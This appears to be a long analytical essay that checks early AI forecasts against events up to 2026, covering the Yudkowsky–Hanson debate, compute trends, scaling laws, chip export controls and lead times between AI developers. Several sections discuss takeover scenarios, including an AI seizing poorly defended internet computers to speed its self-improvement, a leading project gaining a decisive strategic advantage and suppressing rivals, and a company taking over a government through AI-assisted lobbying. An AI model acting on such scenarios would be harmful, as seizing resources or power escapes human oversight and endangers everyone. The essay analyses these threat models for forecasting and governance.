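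On simple designs, Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", a hint that one general mechanism could handle many tasks. The blogger searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The book does contain a related claim, that an AI matching people at biological research would need a mind that could also learn many other jobs.

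The blogger concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though a reader who weighted the questions differently could call it a tie or a large win for Hanson. One commenter was harsher, arguing that if people still disagree about whether a prediction came true once its time has passed, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

### Objections to the verdict on sharing

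Several readers thought Yudkowsky should have won the point about content. One argued that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one, which would surprise someone who expected AIs to build up a shared stock of knowledge. Yudkowsky came close to predicting this in 2008, when he wrote that as computing got cheaper, it would become easier to share the data and have each AI repeat the learning.

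Another reader doubted that averaging weights worked beyond image generators. Someone else cited published examples with other image models and with language models, but agreed that the networks must start from the same initial weights and share their early training. Models from different companies rarely meet that condition. A third commenter said that if one language model learns fact X and another learns fact Y, nobody can easily combine them into a model that has learned both. One defender of the verdict replied that developers seldom try, because the models were all trained on much the same text and combining them would add little.

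Another objection was that the blogger had been too generous to Hanson. In the post that predicted convergence, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He expected standards to form around large stores of organised knowledge such as Cyc. Modern language models are much closer to what he ridiculed, but they do inherit big chunks of human knowledge, as he wrote beneath the post that AI would have to. Readers also disputed the verdict on computing power, and one argued that researchers' time had been scarcer than computing power.

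These objections weaken Hanson's account of how sharing would work, but they give much less support to the idea that improvement would stay inside one system. A company that retrains from scratch using a rival's published method still gains most of what the rival discovered. For improvement to stay local in the way Yudkowsky described, the method itself would have had to be hard to transfer.

### How methods spread between developers

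Methods have spread easily between organizations. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in 2017 as a system for translating text. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later, and other groups soon adapted it to images, speech and the structure of proteins. People also took knowledge with them when they changed jobs, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. These are the information leaks and shared standards on Hanson's list.

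Developers can also pass on what a model has learned without connecting its internals to another model's. They do this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a small language model from Meta on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and the small model learned to follow instructions in a similar style, though it remained much weaker than the OpenAI model.

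Distillation gets around the problem of the two AIs and the apple. The models' internal concepts may well be incompatible, as Yudkowsky expected, but one model can teach the other through ordinary English text, much as people teach each other. Yudkowsky was right that the student model still has to do its own learning, but wrong to think this would stop knowledge from spreading between systems.

Reasoning models provide a stricter test, because their first developer tried to keep the method private. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI described the training only in outline and hid the full chain from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later, and Google followed in December.

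On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in DeepSeek's own tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek also published its main training method, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and receives a reward for getting them right.

DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, to train smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. An Alibaba model trained this way scored 72.6% on problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same model. Copying another system's skill therefore worked better than having the model discover it for itself, the reverse of what Yudkowsky's argument implies.

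This case has limits as evidence. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, so competitors knew what to try, and OpenAI later said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. If it did, that would be another example of diffusion. But people took several months to do the copying, and a takeoff lasting weeks would give them much less time.

### When spreading is too slow

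The effect of a delay depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose that competitors reproduce every advance after a lag L, and that capability doubles in every period D. The leader's advantage is then a factor of

2^(L/D)

If followers are four months behind the leader and capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 1.26 times as capable as they are. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable. If capability doubles every week, the leader is more than 100,000 times as capable, even though information leaks just as quickly in all three cases.

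Hanson guessed that an economy of machine minds would take between a week and a month to double. Growth at that pace would stay widely shared only if competitors could copy advances within days or weeks. They might manage this with AI's help, but taking four months, as DeepSeek did, would be far too slow.

Developers can also make copying harder. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 report on the model. In 2011, Yudkowsky had raised the possibility that AI teams would hide their key insights from competitors, as financial firms do. A company that keeps its best model for internal use makes copying harder still, because outsiders cannot distil a model whose outputs they never see. If that model also does most of the company's research, each improvement can help produce the next before anyone outside learns of it.

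This is the most plausible way for growth to become local again. Anthropic rates Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research, which suggests that the process has started but is far from complete. The project would still be a large company with thousands of employees who could leave for a competitor, and it would depend on chips that other firms design and manufacture, so it would not look much like a brain in a basement. Hanson included this kind of interdependence in his list because suppliers share in a winner's gains.

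In his argument of 3 December, Yudkowsky also described the opposite of local growth, in which most of an AI's improvements come from outside. By that standard, AI development in 2026 is not local. Every leading developer relies on years of work by other groups and on the transformer or a close relative, a design that began in published research.

### The verdict on locality

Yudkowsky's prediction that rival AI designs would stay too different to share improvements has failed. His prediction that a small team would make the decisive progress alone has also failed, at least for progress toward human-level AI. Hanson correctly predicted that designs would converge and improvements would spread, though he was wrong about Cyc and about learning from raw data.

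Yudkowsky did better on the related question of how general a single system would be. He doubted that AI would consist of many narrow systems that could match a person only as a group. He understood this to be Hanson's view, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting it. In 2026, a single model can write software, solve mathematical problems and discuss law. Individual systems have therefore become general, as Yudkowsky expected, while the methods for building them have spread across the industry.

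Yudkowsky's claim that an intelligence explosion would be local has not yet been tested, because no AI has started one. Hanson's prediction about the same period is also untested. Yudkowsky's more careful claim, that gains stay within one system when designs are incompatible, may never be tested, because designs have converged. So far, people have spread improvements through papers, product releases and job changes, and this has been fast enough to keep up with progress that people still largely direct.

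## Did early strategists see how much computing power would matter?

Published methods reach rival developers within months, but the computers needed to exploit them are much harder to get. In 2026 only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Early writers on AI disagreed about whether hardware would matter this much. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the growth of computing power to predict when AI would arrive, while Yudkowsky thought an ordinary desktop computer might already be powerful enough.

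### Dating AI by the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to detect edges and motion as well as a retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

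He checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his estimate, and he thought Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. He expected computers as powerful as the brain to become cheap in the 2020s.

The predicted hardware arrived on time. In 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card for home computers that performs about 8 × 10^13 arithmetic operations a second, although operations and instructions are only roughly comparable. Kurzweil expected more in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), predicting that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by about 2020. The card is about 240 times too slow to meet that prediction, though less precise arithmetic narrows the gap.

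Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and derived an upper one from the brain's connections:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10^17 operations a second

He expected the fastest supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008, and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. They did so in 2005 and 2018. He argued from this and from progress in neuroscience that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century, a deadline still several years away.

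Yudkowsky objected that Moravec had spent many pages on how fast computers would improve and far fewer on whether a mind needs as much computing power as a brain. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted human equivalence in about 2028, although Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Moravec had expected AI "around now". Moravec later became more cautious. In 2009 he thought human equivalence would take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because computers had stopped getting cheaper as quickly (Grace 2015). Grace knew of no evidence for that slowdown.

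Moravec and Bostrom both misjudged how much spending would increase the computing power available for AI. In 1998 the best supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec asked why anyone would tie one up to create a single artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He concluded that AI research would have to wait until the computing power became affordable. Bostrom noted that a $94 million machine would be only twice as fast as the best one running, and inferred that even massive extra funding would add very little computing power in the short term.

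Early strategists made better predictions about how machines would learn. Moravec expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to learn from big collections of examples and pass the results to many cheaper machines. AI companies now do much the same. Bostrom thought neural networks were promising, but he doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of training them, would scale beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers still use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable values.

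### Yudkowsky's desktop computer

On 2 December 2008, in a comment under one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky guessed that someone could build a mind about as formidable as a human one on a desktop computer of that year, or maybe one from 1996. He thought evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and he expected its algorithms to be very inefficient because neurons fire only about 100 times a second. He called the guess a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

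Writers often omit the caveat. *Is it possible to prevent AGI*, a post on LessWrong, gives Yudkowsky's estimate simply as a home computer from 1995. It also reports that Byrnes thought an RTX 4090 and 16 gigabytes of memory would probably be enough. Byrnes compared simulating the brain's neurons to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Even so, the graphics card in his estimate roughly matches Moravec's estimate.

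Yudkowsky thought hardware could matter. In *Hard Takeoff* he imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, so it takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. He supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast. But each later improvement would also run on the larger system and might lead to more improvements, much as adding uranium to a pile can make it critical.

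His desktop estimate also concerned running a finished mind, and developers must first find one. Language models show how different the two costs can be. If a model has N parameters (the values that training adjusts) and learns from D tokens (words or pieces of words), then approximately:

training = 6 × N × D operations

running = 2 × N operations per token

The smallest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations. A good desktop computer of 2008 performed perhaps 5 × 10^10 operations a second. With enough memory, it could have run this model at about three tokens a second, but training the model would have taken it more than 450,000 years. A typical 1996 computer could not have held even 1% of the model in memory. Llama is well short of a human-level mind, so this example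 cannot confirm Yudkowsky's guess, but it makes the part about 2008 seem less absurd.

Hanson gave hardware much more credit. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the 2023 review that scored their debate, quotes his view that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". He expected superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast mental content and computing resources.

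### Spare hardware and the speed of takeoff

Other researchers asked what would happen if hardware and software arrived at different times. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the argument that cheap brain-scale hardware would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, summarised their reply to this argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

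If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, and the AI will at first improve only about as fast as hardware does. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time researchers find those ideas, there will be a "hardware overhang", enough spare computing power to run many copies of the AI or to run it very fast. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI should arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late, and that it was hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

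The two men tended to think software was the obstacle. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Salamon (2011), who worked with Yudkowsky, wrote that most AI researchers suspected the same, and concluded that the first human-level AIs might think far faster than humans do. A year later, Muehlhauser and Salamon were more cautious and declined to assume that hardware trends determine software progress.

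Developers in 2026 train their best models near the limit of what they can afford, and Sandberg expected a gradual start under those conditions. But his summary does not separate the computing power needed to create an AI from the computing power needed to run it, and training itself leaves an overhang. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. By the formulas above, the same computers could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, enough for about 580,000 copies running nonstop at ten tokens a second. Real systems are less efficient, but a company that can train a human-level AI will probably be able to run many copies at once. An early arrival might therefore be less soft than Sandberg thought.

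### The change in 2018

Strategists began to treat computing power as a subject in its own right only at the end of the period. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang complained that policy writers treated hardware as background. A 2016 White House report, for example, had mentioned it only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress. Hwang argued that changes in hardware would also influence AI's wider social effects. Dafoe's research agenda, published later that year, listed computing power as a key input to AI alongside talent, data, insight and money.

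OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published in May 2018, reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, whereas doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI estimated the computing power used to train AlexNet by multiplying the number of graphics processors (two) by their speed, the training time (five and a half days) and an assumed efficiency of 33%. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. It later added older systems and found that the computing power used for training doubled every two years from 1959 to 2012, with little change when funding for AI collapsed. Growth then sped up, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing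 to pay for them.

The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton drew the most general conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten all others by a large margin. He thought researchers kept overlooking this because they worked as if the available computing power were fixed. Moravec had said something similar two decades earlier, when there was much less evidence for it.

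### Extending the trend to 2025

OpenAI's figures allow a simple test. AlexNet used 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a day's work at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. AlphaGo Zero therefore used about

0.0058 × 300,000 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a model of 2025 is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July of that year. The two dates are 93 months apart, which allows 27.4 doublings at the 2018 rate:

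1.5 × 10^23 × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP

The extrapolation is about 50,000 times too high. Training compute grew more than 3,000-fold over those years, but it doubled only about every eight months.

Cost explains most of the gap. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the period, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 5 × 10^26 operations cost about $700 million, while the extrapolated run would have cost about $36 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. It would also have needed about 25,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, most of what the world generates in a year.

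AlphaGo Zero is also a misleading starting point, because it used far more computing power than other systems of its time. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. The early growth had been easy, too, because researchers began with one or two graphics cards and could move to hundreds without spending much by industrial standards.

Carey (2018), writing for AI Impacts two months after OpenAI's post, warned that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI also expected cost to end the trend eventually and forecast only that it might last "several more years". It added that absolute limits were far away, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware and the largest training runs used machines worth only a few million dollars. But a $5 million budget that doubled every 3.4 months would reach $1 trillion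 in five years.

Some readers treated the coming slowdown as a reason to expect less from AI. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined whether training runs might match the brain before the trend stopped, using Carey's milestone of the computing needed to run a human brain for 18 years. The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2008, for instance, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that simulating the brain's individual spiking neurons would take 10^18 operations a second.

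| Estimate of the brain's power | Operations in 18 years | Comparison with training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^14 a second | 6 × 10^22 | AlphaGo Zero passed it in 2017 |
| Bostrom, upper estimate: 10^17 a second | 6 × 10^25 | Grok 4 was well past it in 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^18 a second | 6 × 10^26 | Grok 4 came close to it in 2025 |

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so passing the lowest estimate did not produce a mind like an 18-year-old's. The higher estimates fall in the years when models became broadly capable. They match better than Yudkowsky's criticism of such calculations would suggest, but the estimates spanned a factor of 10,000, so at least one was likely to be close.

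### Why companies kept buying more

In 2020, OpenAI researchers found a regularity that made large training runs a safer investment. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next token. When they increased model size and data sensibly, the loss L fell with computing power C according to

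L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by about 11%. This relation held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and small reductions in loss came with large gains in ability. Developers could also predict results before paying for them. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than 1/10,000 of its computing power.

The first version of the scaling law was a poor guide to dividing a computing budget between model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. The paper's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size, on a similar compute budget because it learned from more than four times as much data. Greater spending on computing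 power had brought predictable progress even when the budget was divided poorly, and dividing it better brought more.

Hanson was right that old methods would improve with more computing, but falling prices explain only a small part of the increase in computing used for training. AlexNet's graphics cards cost about $500 each. An H100 costs about $30,000 and does about 600 times as much work, so a dollar buys roughly ten times as much computing. Over the same period, the largest training runs grew a billionfold, from 5 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The remaining factor of a hundred million came from higher spending, as developers used far more chips, paid about 60 times as much for each one and ran them for longer.

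Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Some of this pays for buildings and ordinary cloud services, but the total is close to three quarters of the $1 trillion that OpenAI gave in 2018 as the whole world's hardware budget.

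Electricity has also become a limit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers cannot add that much power as quickly as they can order chips.

### Could better algorithms have replaced the hardware?

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that researchers also had to discover which algorithms to run. In response to the 2023 review, one of them argued that researchers in 2008 would still have needed years to invent modern language models if they had been given today's chips, but could have made rapid progress on their existing computers if they had been given today's papers.

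OpenAI's 2018 figures give this argument some support. Training the original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's total. Ten of the best graphics cards of 2008 could have done that in about a month, assuming the same 33% efficiency and enough memory. A small team with 2008 hardware could therefore have trained the transformer, the design behind every leading language model, if anyone had thought of it.

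The argument is weaker for models that people would find useful. Training GPT-J, a modest 2021 language model with 6 billion parameters, took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. The US government built Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, for nuclear weapons research. At full speed, it would have needed more than five months to train GPT-J and about ten years to train GPT-3. With the papers from the future, building an early language model in 2008 would have been possible for a government but not for a team in a basement.

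Algorithms did improve quickly. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the transformer beat an earlier translation system with 61 times less training compute three years later, and that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with eight times less one year later. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Training compute grew about fivefold a year from AlexNet to Grok 4, so hardware contributed more, but not overwhelmingly so.

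The contributions of computing power and better algorithms are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models without various innovations to see how much each one had helped (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Together with published results, these experiments explained less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Most of the rest depended on scale, because the transformer's advantage over older designs grows as models get larger. This counts against the thought experiment about researchers limited to 2008 computers, who would have seen only a small part of the benefit. The smaller benefit at that scale also helps explain why nobody found these methods sooner.

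The old disagreement has returned as a question about the future. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that improve software so quickly that capability soars on existing chips. That is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2008, except that the existing chips now fill data centres. The usual objection is that researchers need computing power for experiments, however clever they are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expresses the objection with a standard formula from economics:

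Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is computing power, L is the amount of research labour, including work by AI, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing. If K stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even unlimited labour would then make research at most 32 times as fast. With ρ at −0.5 the ceiling is only 4, and with ρ at zero there is no ceiling. A small change in ρ can therefore make the difference between a modest acceleration and an explosive one, and nobody has measured ρ for research done largely by AI.

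### Chips as a policy lever

Sandberg wondered in 2010 whether governments might reduce the danger of a sudden takeoff by deliberately slowing the improvement of computer chips, but doubted that anyone would want to. On 7 October 2022, the US government tried a related policy against a single rival, restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed the H800, a chip with slower connections to other chips, to comply with the rules, and DeepSeek bought H800s and trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The government extended the restrictions to the H800 in October 2023.

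The US government has since relaxed part of the policy. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (HotHardware, August 2026) reports that Nvidia's latest forecast still assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

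In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues explained why chips make a better target for policy than data or algorithms. Governments can count chips and withhold them, whereas an algorithm can be emailed across a border. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and only a few firms can make the most advanced chips.

Governments have also used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in a law that took effect in January 2026, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25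 floating-point operations. The resulting duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them a year later.

Algorithmic progress makes fixed thresholds like these less effective over time. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a level of performance that took 10^25 operations to reach in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later, far below the European threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold, but it would then cover many more developers.

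### Scoring the claims about hardware

Yudkowsky's position needs separate scores for running a human-level mind and for creating one, because running it might take very little hardware even if creating it takes a great deal. Hanson and Moravec also get separate scores for the importance of computing power and for the reason developers had more of it.

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
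| Moravec: brain-scale hardware becomes cheap in the 2020s | Held up | A $1,599 graphics card comes close to his estimate |
| Moravec and Sutton: AI improves as researchers get more computing power | Held up | Scaling laws and the models built on them |
| Moravec: AI research must wait for affordable machines | Failed | Companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on single training runs |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys a brain's computing power by about 2020 | Partly held up | Prices fell, but too slowly for his higher estimate |
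| Hanson: cheaper hardware drives success in AI | Partly held up | Computing power mattered, but spending grew far more than prices fell |
| Yudkowsky: progress comes mainly from algorithms, without vast hardware | Failed up to 2026 | Compute grew faster than algorithmic efficiency, and much of that efficiency appears only at scale |
| Yudkowsky: a human-level mind could run on an old desktop computer | Not yet tested | Nobody has built a human-level mind, let alone an efficient one |
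| Bostrom, and Shulman and Sandberg: spare hardware makes takeoff faster | Not yet tested | The first human-level AI has not arrived |
| The 2018 trend, extended to 2025 | Partly held up | Growth continued, but the total was about 50,000 times too high |

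## Has one project pulled far ahead of the rest?

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought one project might win outright even if its rivals could copy its methods. He compared the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff is shorter than the head start, the leader becomes superintelligent before any rival begins its own takeoff, and probably has a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. If it used that advantage to suppress its competitors, it would create what Bostrom called a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI.

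### The lead-time argument

To estimate a realistic head start, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | Leader | Months until the rival had it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
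| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that the gap between a leading project and its followers was typically a few months to a few years. Spying, published research and the mere news that something could be done all helped followers catch up. He thought surveillance and globalisation might shorten the gap but not eliminate it, because a rival that had chosen the wrong approach would need months to switch even if it could watch the leader closely. One member of Grace's reading group doubted this, asking why a rival with access to the leader's code could not simply run it.

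Suppose that takeoff, the period between human level and superintelligence, is equally long for every project, and that the leader enters it four months before the next project. The leader finishes before the follower starts only if takeoff lasts less than four months. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has been superintelligent for almost four months when the follower starts. If it lasts three years, both projects are in takeoff together for 32 months.

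Bostrom thought the leading project could pull far ahead even if its takeoff overlapped with a rival's. He imagined a one-year takeoff in which a project needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start would then reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. He compared the projects to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the first starts down the other side.

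Under his equation for runaway growth, capability in that example would become infinite 18 months after the crossover. Suppose a second project follows the same curve four months later. When the leader passes the crossover, it is only 1.3 times as capable as its rival, but by the time it has improved a thousandfold, it is about 170 times as capable.

A project with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, which Stalin rejected. Bostrom thought that people and governments hold back partly because they dislike gambling everything they have, and that an AI might not share this reluctance.

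### How large an advantage would a project need?

Christiano doubted that a small group could pull far ahead. In a guest section of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he pointed out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or an alliance. A small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is enormous. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

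A reader objected that a project could seize power without producing half of the world's output, for example by taking control of the right armies or by stealing efficiently. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal from them. He added that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest share of world output. Other readers discussed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Disease and local allies were much of the reason they won, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, answered that an AI could find local allies too.

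Christiano's figure depends on the size of the project, and projects have become much larger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned an average of about $180 billion each in capital spending for 2026. A company spending this much would need less than a hundredfold gain in productivity to match a billion-dollar team that had become 10,000 times as productive. Only part of the money goes to AI, but his objection is weaker against these companies than against the small teams people had in mind in 2014.

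Grace raised the separate problem that very capable AI need not all work for the same owner. If a company sells its AI to thousands of customers, the copies together might outperform all of humanity while each works for a different customer. Whether a company gains a decisive advantage therefore depends partly on whether it sells its best technology or keeps it.

### Could a slow takeoff still produce one winner?

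In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast, but argued that one project could still pull far ahead. Even under that assumption, he gave a chance of more than 30% that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

A warship of 1870 could defeat whole fleets built a few decades earlier. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier, so a 30-year lead would have been decisive. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be as decisive.

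He then explained how a project could keep such a lead. He imagined projects that each make discoveries and choose whether to share or hoard them. Every project can use the public discoveries, but only the leader can use the ones it hoards, so it can stay ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because people and institutions would be mostly the same. Investors or governments could support a project for years while it sold nothing. He predicted that the leading AI companies would at some point "go quiet".

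One of his figures is wrong. He supposed that a one-year lead might shrink to six months during the takeoff, and compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches the 30 years he considered decisive only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas its rival lacks and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If general progress becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and closes the same gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

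Faster progress thus shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century, at least if most discoveries came from outside the leading project. When a reader suggested that his main claim still held, he answered that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion.

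He still thought that AI was probably more likely than earlier technologies to give someone a decisive advantage, and that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one. He pictured the company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, not going to war with it.

### Who has led since 2023

OpenAI came closest to a long lead. Its GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

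This is roughly what Kokotajlo's correction implies, since leads became shorter as progress sped up. But the pace of progress on the index only about doubled, while the typical time at the top fell to less than a seventh of the year GPT-4 spent there. Competition must explain much of the difference. The count is by model, so it includes cases where a company overtook its own older model, and a short stay at the top doesn't prove that a rival has caught up.

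Scores from different developers give a better idea of the gaps. Epoch's table from mid-2026 includes these models:

| Developer | Country | Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 |
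| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 149.7 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 |

Anthropic nearly matched OpenAI's April score less than seven weeks later. The uncertainty in each score is several points, so the difference between them is too small to show which company is ahead, and the gap between them and Google could be smaller than it looks. Alibaba's model, the best Chinese one in the table, scored about as high as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier, which puts it about that far behind the American companies.

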